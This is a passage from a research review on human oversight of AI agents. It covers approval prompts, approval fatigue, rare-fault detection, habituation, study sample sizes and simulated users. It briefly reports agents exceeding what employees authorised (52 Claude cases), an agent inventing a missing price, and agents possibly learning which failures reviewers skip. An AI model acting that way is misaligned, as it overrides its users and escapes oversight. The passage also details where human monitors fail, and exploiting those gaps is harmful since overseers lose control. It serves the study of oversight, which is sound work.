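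The two rates might not improve together, because a plan can deal only with problems that someone could foresee. In the aquarium task, a user could write "we live in Washington State" into the plan before the agent started. But nobody would think to write "don't make up the youth price", because that problem arises only when the agent looks for the price and can't find it. The problems that remain after good planning are therefore likely to be unexpected, and they may be harder to recognise because the agent appears to be doing what the user agreed to.

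This also makes the intervention rates difficult to compare. Even if participants are randomly assigned to strategies, the problems they go on to face are not randomly assigned. A plan-based strategy might improve people's supervision without raising the intervention rate, because it leaves them with harder cases. It also leaves fewer cases, which makes the rate less precise.

Participants' interviews or comments pointed to a further reason. According to Chen and colleagues, having the controls wasn't enough, and people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement. A stop button is always available, so its presence doesn't indicate when to press it. The aquarium participants had the same difficulty, since they could have taken over the browser at any point but didn't know that the agent was about to guess.

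No strategy came out best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it, and reviewed its work afterwards. The interviews show that developers find these steps worthwhile, but they don't show how many errors each step prevents. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately.

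### What the three sets of results can support

The studies differ in what participants could do and in what counted as success:

| Study | Participants | What they oversaw | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 employees of a technology company | Finished answers to questions | Judging correctly whether the answer was right |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 people recruited online and by word of mouth | Recordings of an agent on mock websites | Avoiding the manipulation |
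| Chen and colleagues | 48 people | An agent on the live web | Fewer problematic actions, and correcting those that appeared |

The controlled test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison of two interfaces. Each participant used both, and the answers they reviewed included right and wrong ones. The test is good evidence that reviewers can miss many errors even with a well-designed trace, knowledge of agents, five minutes and a browser. With 12 participants, it can't rule out a fairly large effect on accuracy in either direction. Participants reviewed work that was already finished, so the test can't show whether they would have prevented harm.

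Tang and colleagues tested a broader range of participants in a more hostile setting. Their results support the claim that a person with a cautious agent avoids more manipulation than the same person alone, but not that supervision makes the agent safer, which would require a comparison with the agent alone. Because the study used recordings, everyone who saw a task judged the same agent behaviour. However, the study could test only whether people noticed a problem and objected, not whether a real agent would have stopped in time.

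Chen and colleagues come closest to testing the whole chain, because the agent was running and an intervention could change the outcome. But a live agent doesn't make the same mistake for every participant. Their most useful contribution is probably counting prevention and correction separately, since a single figure for harm would have hidden the difference. Neither rate covers interruptions of an agent that is doing nothing wrong.

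## Why can an interface work in the laboratory and fail in use?

People in a laboratory study know that researchers are watching them. They meet faults often, finish in an hour or so, work on material that isn't theirs, and usually lose nothing by refusing a request. Someone supervising an agent at work faces roughly the opposite conditions in all five respects. These differences don't all bias results in the same direction. Frequent faults and refusals without consequences probably make an interface look safer than it is, but people also take risks in a laboratory that they wouldn't take with their own money, which can make it look less safe. So subtracting a fixed amount from an interface's laboratory result won't predict how well it works in use.

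Computer security offers the best-documented comparison, because researchers have studied browser warnings both in laboratories and among millions of ordinary users.

### Being watched, and using somebody else's account

People in a study may be more careful than usual because they guess that something is about to go wrong, or less careful because they assume the researchers won't let them come to harm. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks. Some played a role with an account that wasn't theirs, while others used their own accounts and passwords. At each login, the researchers gave a stronger sign that the connection wasn't secure and recorded whether people still entered the password.

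The role players behaved less securely than people who used their own passwords and so had something to lose. But 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still logged in when the researchers removed a picture that customers had chosen to help them recognise the genuine site.

Most studies of approval prompts resemble the role-playing condition. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers decided how to handle invented invoices. The testers in Anthropic's experiment also had nothing of their own at risk, and they knew someone was evaluating them. Developers protecting their own files might refuse dangerous commands more often than the testers.

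Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov (2011) repeated a laboratory study of certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't verify a site's identity. In the original study, by Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), more than half of the participants clicked through each browser's existing warning on a bank's site. In the repeat, participants behaved very differently in the laboratory from how they said they would at home, and they attributed the difference to the safety of the laboratory. Self-reports aren't reliable evidence of behaviour at home either, so the repeat showed that the laboratory setting was a problem but not how large a problem it was.

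Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, examined data on more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's certificate warnings. Users heeded most of these warnings, although many researchers had come to think that people ignore them. But users clicked through 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

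The browsers had changed since the laboratory studies, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't isolate the effect of the laboratory. Clicking through a certificate warning isn't always a mistake, because a harmless site with a badly configured certificate can trigger one. Still, the field data are good evidence that people heed some warnings in daily life, and that a discouraging laboratory result doesn't mean every interface of the same kind will fail. The gap between Chrome's two kinds of warning suggests that design and context matter a great deal.

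### Refusing costs nothing in a study

In a typical study, a participant who refuses a benign request moves on to the next one. At work, the same refusal delays a job the person wants done, and they may have to explain it to somebody. People using the ledger refused about 14% of benign requests. A user facing dozens of prompts a day would probably not keep refusing that many.

Users might start approving more readily, or they might get rid of the prompts. Many Claude Code users do the latter, according to Anthropic's data. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as permission to run anything in Python. 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't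 ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Participants in most laboratory studies can't switch off the prompt, so those studies measure how well it works when people have to answer it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an interface stops 61% of harmful actions when it's on, but a quarter of sessions run without it. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, the interface stops about 46% of them overall. The true figure could be higher if people turn the prompt off for their safest work, or lower if they turn it off for their most ambitious work.

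### Rare faults are easier to miss

Half the requests in the ledger study were malicious, and every website in the study by Tang and colleagues contained a dark pattern. Harm is much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, whether harmful or not. (A Claude model made these classifications, and some of the actions may have been simulations.)

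People are worse at finding faults when faults are rare, and this effect is separate from the arithmetic of prevalence described earlier. In visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated it with people searching for tools in cluttered images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect with road hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images.

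Training doesn't remove the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports it in people who had just completed their training. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a test in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also added the same 100 cases to a hospital's normal workload over many months, so that cancer remained rare. In the normal workload, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double the rate in the test. The setting also differed, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

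The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-search game, who were looking for 78 illegal items, spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent's reviewer may be in a similar position, because any one type of bad request, such as a summary file that contains raw data, could be very rare even if bad requests as a whole aren't.

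#### Why people miss rare targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers explain the effect as a change in criterion rather than in sensitivity. In this account, people demand more evidence before they report a target, and may also stop searching sooner, but they are no worse at telling targets from other objects.

Figures from *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* show the pattern. When half the images contained a target, 141 people found about 60% of the targets and raised false alarms on 2% of the other images. When one image in ten contained a target, they found about 40% and raised false alarms on 0.4%. Using the formulas given earlier, d′ is about 2.3 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, while c rises from about 0.9 to 1.45. (These are rough values calculated from group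 averages.)

People reviewing approval prompts with the ledger had a d′ of 1.77 and a c of 0.19. If c rose by the same 0.55 and d′ didn't change, they would approve about 44% of unsafe requests instead of 24%, and refuse about 5% of safe ones instead of 14%. This is only an illustration, because reading a request is a different task from searching an image, and the approval-prompt studies described earlier didn't vary prevalence. But it suggests that a study where half the requests are malicious could badly overestimate the share of them that a reviewer would stop in real work.

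Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, a reviewer who misses a rare fault may have been thinking about something else rather than requiring stronger evidence before refusing, in which case asking the reviewer to be more suspicious won't help much.

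Feedback seems to matter too. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood-cell images in which people leaned towards reporting no target only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Perhaps people who are repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct come to expect nothing. In some simpler sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets when real ones became rare.

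When agent users approve a safe action, they usually see the job go well and learn that approving was right, but they may not find out for weeks that an action they approved was harmful. This seems likely to push people towards approving, though that is a guess based on research into other tasks.

#### Attempts to reduce the effect

Researchers have tried many remedies, and most have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review several of them:

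| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Using eye tracking to show people where they haven't looked | No more thorough search, and no smaller effect |
| Showing half the items at a time | No reduction |
| Recording people on video | Better detection overall, but the effect remained |
| Making people wait before they answer | Didn't eliminate the effect |
| Having two people search | Mixed results |
| Asking which item looks most like the target | Eliminated the effect |
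| Asking that question, then asking whether the item really is a target | The effect came back |
| Adding a burst of frequent targets with feedback | Reduced the effect |

Several of these resemble ideas for approval prompts, such as greying out the approve button for five seconds. The search research gives uncertain support for that idea. Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which a forced delay did lessen the shift in criterion. The last three rows may be more useful. People can apparently pick out the most suspicious item even when targets are rare, but the trouble returns when they have to decide whether to act on it, as they must at every approval prompt.

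Becker and colleagues tested the last remedy with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of ordinary trials contained a T. Mixing in 50 more trials with known targets, and telling students the answer each time, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students hadn't simply become more willing to report a T.

The benefit depended on which target people practised finding. In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os, and the more often a letter appeared in the added trials, the more they improved at finding it. Practice with prohibited email addresses might therefore do little to help a reviewer spot raw invoice rows. This limits plans to add test cases to live work, because whoever chooses them has to know roughly what the real faults will look like.

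### Habituation takes longer than a study session

The 20-minute sessions in the ledger study were too short to reveal much habituation, which is the loss of attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused far less often after 50 prompts, so even one long session can reduce how often people refuse. A person who uses an agent every day may see 50 prompts in a morning.

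*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two longer experiments. The first used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's responses to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. In the second, people saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their phones over three weeks, and they heeded the warnings less as the weeks went by.

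Varying the look of a warning slowed this decline considerably in both experiments. This is one of the more promising results in this area, because the second experiment measured people's behaviour over weeks rather than their opinions of a design. But changing a warning's appearance can only keep people looking at it. In the invoice case, a plain prompt in new colours would still leave out the file's history.

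Users may also bring habits from older interfaces to a new one. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, varied the wording and layout of a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made them less likely to agree. These users presumably cared more about privacy than most, yet years of licence agreements seem to have taught them to click "accept". If an approval prompt looks like other dialogs, users may approve it out of habit from the first day.

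Companies often try to counter inattention with training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial of such training at UC San Diego Health. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees, some of whom got training if they clicked the link. On average, trained employees failed the simulations only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. How recently employees had completed the annual security course made no reliable difference to their failure rate. Most people spent very little time on the training page, whereas paid participants in a laboratory would find the training harder to avoid.

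The choice of phishing message affected the click rate far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked a link to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. A test with only one of those messages would have made the same workforce look either very careful or very careless. The trial studied email rather than AI agents, but a company that plans to rely on trained reviewers should want evidence that its own training is more effective.

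### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, the best-known field figure about agents. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic describes the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This may well be happening, but an approval rate can't show whether it is.

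If p is the share of requests that are unsafe, U the unsafe approval rate and F the false refusal rate, the overall approval rate is:

A = pU + (1 − p)(1 − F)

When p is small, U has almost no influence on the result. Suppose that 1% of requests are unsafe. These two invented reviewers both approve 93% of requests:

| Reviewer | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | All requests approved |
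|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every unsafe request | 0% | 6.1% | 93% |
| Catches none | 100% | 7.1% | 93% |

If only 1% of requests are unsafe, a reviewer who refused only those would approve 99%. People who approve 93% are therefore refusing more requests than they need to for safety, though they may have other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different method.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. The plan rejections count against the idea that users approve everything by reflex. The gap between the two rates is weaker evidence that users neglect permission prompts, because someone may reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach, while a request to run a routine test gives them much less to disagree with.

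Better evidence of carelessness would be a low refusal rate for requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides this evidence, but it has the drawbacks of a laboratory study. There is also some evidence that people review carefully in real work. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee had authorised, and some came from sessions where the employee had refused the action. Anthropic's classifier let 17% of the 52 through, and the company acknowledged that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review each action.

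Anthropic has also tried to compare harm in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison measures harm more directly than an approval rate does. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all use.

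#### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

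Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, and it fits what Dhanorkar and Passi heard from the developers they interviewed, who combined preset limits with monitoring and later review. A company that looked only at approvals would conclude that its users had stopped overseeing the agent.

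However, not every interruption prevents harm. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some stopped it because they already had what they needed. Some of the corrections may have stopped dangerous actions in time, but the data don't show how many did, or how many dangerous actions users missed.

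Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the product very heavily. People who found it unreliable had probably left, which could raise the average use of auto-approval even if no individual changed their habits.

Agents change over time too. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they were paying less attention or because there was less to correct.

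### Does long use make people worse overseers?

A reviewer who approves commands out of habit could still recognise a bad one if they looked at it carefully. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents also erodes the skills people need to recognise one.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what the machine is doing, but still has to step in when it fails. A developer who lets an agent write all the code has fewer chances to notice how such code goes wrong, and someone who learns to program with an agent may never acquire that skill. People are then least prepared for the rare and difficult failures that most require their help.

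Mitchell and colleagues add that the harm could compound, because developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. A tired reviewer tends to approve a plan that reads smoothly. If that approval counts as success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve, and the next reviewer will have even less reason to think carefully. An agent might also learn which kinds of failure people don't check for.

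The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on decades of research into other automated systems, early studies of people using AI, and developers' own accounts. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they weren't supervising an agent. In interviews, experienced developers said they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people take shortcuts now, but not that they took fewer when they started or that they have lost the ability to check.

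None of this evidence comes from tracking the same overseers for months to measure whether they catch fewer of an agent's mistakes. The argument about training is also a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop. The claim that agents make people worse overseers is therefore plausible but unproven, although similar claims are well supported for some other kinds of automation.

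Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan that is much harder to follow. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since judging an explanation takes the same skills that are weakening. Both replies give reasonable grounds for thinking adaptation might fail, but neither shows that it has. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users fits adaptation at least as well as it fits declining skill.

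A short study could easily give the wrong answer about whether people lose skill as they rely on an agent. In the coding-agent study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved more silent defects in the second round than in the first, perhaps because they were learning what to look for. If skill does fade over months of reliance, a session of an hour or two would test people while they are still improving.

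## How much data does a convincing study need?

The number of participants a study needs depends on the claim. Twelve people may be enough to discover that users misread a prompt. It can take several hundred to show that one prompt leads to fewer unsafe approvals than another, or that the safer prompt doesn't interfere with legitimate work.

### Why 120 decisions can be worth 60

Suppose 20 people each respond to six unsafe requests, giving 120 decisions. Some people are careful and others click through, so someone who approves one unsafe request is more likely than average to approve the next. In the extreme case, each person approves everything or refuses everything, and the 120 decisions carry no more information than one decision from each person. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments with primates, gives the strict rule of thumb that researchers who play one animal two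 sounds, 20 times each, have a sample size of one.

The design effect measures how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. ρ is 0 if one decision doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if the person always decides the same way. Dividing the total number of decisions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent decisions. With six decisions per person and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2, so 120 decisions are equivalent to about 60 independent ones.

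Longer sessions are a poor substitute for more people. When ρ is 0.2, six decisions from one person provide as much information as three independent decisions, and sixty provide as much as about 4.7. However many decisions one person makes, they can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent decisions, which is five in this case.

### How many people the ledger comparison needs

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 32.5% of unsafe requests with the full log and 24.2% with the ledger. Researchers trying to confirm a difference of that size usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the interfaces were equally good.

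For two approval rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent decisions per interface is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 32.5% and 24.2%, n is about 458 decisions per interface. Doubling that for a design effect of 2 and dividing by six decisions per person gives 153 people per interface. The actual study had 20 per interface, which on these assumptions gave it about 17% power.

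The answer depends heavily on ρ and on the true difference, neither of which anyone knows in advance:

| ρ | Design effect | People per interface for an 8.3-point difference | People per interface for a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 77 | 219 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 115 | 329 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 153 | 438 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 229 | 657 |

The value of 0.2 for ρ is an assumption, and it may be too high for this task. Hossain and colleagues' interval for the difference (−19.7 to 3.8 points) is only slightly wider than 120 independent decisions per interface would give, which suggests a lower ρ. But their model also adjusts for differences between scenarios, which can narrow the interval, so its width doesn't give a reliable estimate of ρ. A pilot study could provide a better one.

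The 8.3 points could also be too optimistic. With 20 people per interface and a ρ of 0.2, a difference has to reach about 16 points to be significant, nearly twice the assumed true difference. Small studies that report a significant difference will therefore tend to exaggerate it. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* describes this problem in research on perception. It is better to plan a larger study around the smallest improvement that would matter in practice than around the difference a small study found.

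Comparing two interfaces with 153 people each would take 306 people, which is feasible, since Li and colleagues recruited 303 for their study of deceptive agents. A within-subjects design could need far fewer. If each person handled six unsafe requests with each interface, about 61 people in total would be enough. But this assumes that the ledger helps everyone about equally and that using one interface doesn't affect how people respond to the other, which is doubtful for approval prompts.

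### Scenarios are a sample too

A study with thousands of participants can still mislead if it uses only a few scenarios. In the coding-agent study, for example, some silent defects were much harder for participants to resolve than others.

The advantage of one interface over another can also vary between scenarios. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ledger's lead over the log has a standard deviation of 15 points across the kinds of unsafe request that users meet. If a study uses six scenarios, the choice of scenarios alone gives the average lead a standard error of about 6 points (15/√6). Recruiting more participants does not reduce this error. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 36 scenarios.

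Using more scenarios can also reduce the number of participants needed. In the perception research, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups took 450 people with one stimulus, 300 with two and 205 with 16.

A mixed-effects model can treat both the participants and the scenarios as samples from larger populations. A simple version for the ledger comparison would be:

log-odds of approval = a + (b + sₖ) × ledger + uᵢ + vₖ

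Log-odds express a probability on a scale without limits. The "ledger" term is 1 for the ledger and 0 for the log, so b is the ledger's average effect. The term uᵢ accounts for person i's general inclination to approve, vₖ for the difficulty of scenario k, and sₖ for differences between scenarios in how much the ledger helps.

Hossain and colleagues' model includes the equivalents of uᵢ and vₖ, but not sₖ. It therefore allows some scenarios to be harder than others but assumes that the ledger changes the log-odds by the same amount in all of them. If that assumption is wrong, their interval is too narrow for a claim about new scenarios, although it may be fine for the scenarios they used.

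Researchers also need to keep some scenarios aside for testing. If a designer adjusts a prompt until it works on the invoice case, that success doesn't show that it will work on other cases. Hossain and colleagues developed the software monitor behind the ledger on 12 pairs of attack and harmless templates, then tested it on 24 others. The monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, but those 120 were five variants of each of 24 attacks, and the researchers warn against treating variants as independent attacks. A later replication needs new scenarios as well as new people. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a comparable set of new scenarios, and often a larger one.

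### Showing that a failure is rare

A company may want to claim that reviewers almost never approve a certain kind of harmful request. If reviewers actually miss 5% of these requests, the chance that they catch n independent requests in a row is 0.95ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% when n reaches 59, so 59 requests without a miss are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%.

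For larger samples, researchers can use the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Claiming a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 harmful requests without a miss, and claiming one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Allowing one miss raises the number of requests needed to claim a rate below 5% from 59 to 93. The researchers have to decide on that plan before they start, because otherwise they could keep adding requests after each miss.

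The trials have to be independent here too. Ten people who each catch six harmful requests provide 60 successes, but with a design effect of 2 these are equivalent to about 30 independent successes, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10% rather than 5%. If all 60 requests are versions of one scenario, the bound applies only to that scenario.

Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and asks how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a claim that no user has ever approved a harmful action, because someone must have checked which actions were harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, it takes about 59,000 requests in ordinary use to observe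 59 harmful ones, which is a strong practical reason to use seeded errors.

No group of reviewers in the approval-prompt studies came close to such a low miss rate. For now, companies are more likely to be able to make this kind of claim about an execution gate.

### When "no difference" isn't good enough

A new prompt that prevents harm should also leave legitimate work largely unaffected. To show this, researchers need a non-inferiority test. They choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, and then try to rule out a larger one.

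Suppose the margin is five percentage points, so the new prompt may cause at most five more false refusals per 100 legitimate requests. To pass, the whole interval for the difference in legitimate approvals must lie above −5 points. The ledger fails this test against the log because its interval runs from −10.9 to 7.5 points.

This can take more people than showing the benefit does. If people approve 87.5% of legitimate requests with both interfaces, the study needs about 686 independent decisions per interface for 80% power. With six legitimate requests per person and a ρ of 0.2, that is 229 people, compared with 153 for the test of unsafe approvals. If the ledger lowers the approval rate for legitimate requests by 1.7 points, the study's best estimate, the true difference is much closer to the margin and the study needs about 555 people.

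The margin should depend on how much harm a false refusal does. A five-point margin might be acceptable for bank transfers but too large for an agent that asks permission 200 times a day. Companies should also compare each new version with a fixed baseline. If five successive versions each lose four points against the one before, every version passes a five-point test, but legitimate approvals fall by 20 points in total.

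An equivalence test is stricter, because the interval has to exclude an important difference in either direction. A non-significant result doesn't exclude one. With 17% power, about five in six studies would find no significant difference between the log and the ledger even if the ledger prevented 8.3 unsafe approvals in every 100. A company that wanted to call a cheap prompt "just as safe" as an expensive one could therefore run a small study. Reporting the interval and comparing it with a margin chosen beforehand prevents this.

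### Choosing the analysis beforehand

Hossain and colleagues compared four interfaces, which makes six possible pairs, and reported seven outcomes. If no interface had any effect on anything, about two of those 42 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who reported only those two could make a useless design look promising. (Hossain and colleagues reported all seven outcomes for every interface and focused on one comparison.)

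Preregistration limits this kind of selection. Before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan that states the main outcome, the comparison, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical model. For an approval interface, the plan should also list which requests count as unsafe. In Yan's study, for example, the unsafe approval rate depends on whether the phone call to the airport counts as unsafe. Either choice is defensible, but only if the researcher makes it without knowing which one favours the new design.

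The plan should also specify when recruitment will stop. A researcher who tests for significance five times as the data come in, and stops at the first positive result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Statistical methods can correct for this if the researcher plans the extra tests. Preregistration lets readers distinguish planned analyses from exploratory ones, which researchers can still run.

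### What small studies are good for

Small studies are well suited to finding out what can go wrong and why. If a quarter of users would misread a label, a study of 12 people has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. Watching that person also helps the designer fix the label more than knowing the error rate would. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in a study of 12 people that reviewers accept wrong answers when the agent's process looks sensible, which they couldn't have learned from counting errors alone.

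Sometimes a single case is enough to show a fault. If the agent keeps deleting email after a user types "STOP OPENCLAW", the stop control is faulty, even if it works for other users.

But small studies often miss rarer problems. A problem that affects one user in 20 has less than an even chance of appearing among 12 people. If none of the 12 has trouble, up to about 22% of users still might. Interviews and observation are therefore most useful early, when designers are choosing what to build and what to measure.

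### Can simulated users replace participants?

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of study participants, which would make a sample of 306 cheap, but the evidence from 2026 on whether this works is mostly discouraging.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reports the most relevant test. It uses results from an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer and chose whether to rely on the finished answer or look it up themselves. When the agent sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90% of the time. One model given the same kind of question relied on it 5% of the time, and another did so 95% of the time.

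In a more careful version with larger models, the best one was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and by 8.3 points on the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law. Repeating the experiment with the same number of people would give an expected error of about 3.5 points, and assuming that the subject made no difference would give 4.6. The 8.3-point error is as large as the ledger's lead over the log. Wang and Hu tested only open models, so stronger ones may do better, but other studies suggest that general ability isn't enough.

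*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who asked a customer-service agent for help. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. This is a serious flaw in a stand-in for an overseer, because the main purpose of an oversight study is to find out when people object.

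The results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulated user moved the same agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The simulations' predictions were off by an average of 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. A company that tested its interface only on simulated users could miss the people for whom it works worst.

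Simulated users do no better with visual interfaces. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared where GPT and 3,431 people first clicked on a screen, using tasks from 12 real studies. The pattern of clicks differed significantly in 53% of tasks, and neither detailed personas nor a newer reasoning model made GPT's clicks much more human. The authors work at UXtweak, which sells tools for research with real users, so they have an interest in this result. The remaining 47% of tasks aren't necessarily matches, though, since a non-significant difference doesn't establish equivalence.

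#### Using simulations to need fewer people

A more modest proposal is to recruit some people and simulate the rest. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested this with "digital twins", models built to predict a particular person's answers from a detailed profile. The twins help only if they predict who will respond more or less strongly than others in the same experimental condition. If the correlation between predicted and actual responses within each condition is r, the twins can replace at most a share of about r² of the participants.

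Across 12 classic behavioural experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would reduce the required sample by at most 6.7%, or about 10 people out of 153. In practice, the twins couldn't make up for a 10% shortfall in the planned sample. One twin experiment reproduced the average human effect quite well, with a standardised difference of 0.94 compared with 0.76 for people, but its correlation was almost zero. A simulation can therefore match the average effect without reducing the number of participants needed. In a second test, on attitudes towards the opposing political party, newer models including GPT-5.4 raised the largest possible reduction only to 6.9%.

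None of these studies had simulated users approve or refuse an agent's actions, so a direct test could turn out better. But in the *Beyond Accuracy* study described earlier, language models acting as overseers caught nearly every planted error, whereas people have often approved harmful actions. A simulated reviewer that vigilant would make a poor interface look safe.

Simulated users are more useful before a study begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that generates 50 simulated respondents and lets researchers read their reasoning to check whether different groups would interpret a question as intended. Researchers can then fix the wording before recruiting participants. The same approach could expose an ambiguous scenario or a missing answer option in a test of approval prompts. Errors in the simulation would do little harm because the results would still come from human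 participants.

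## What do other safety-critical fields require?

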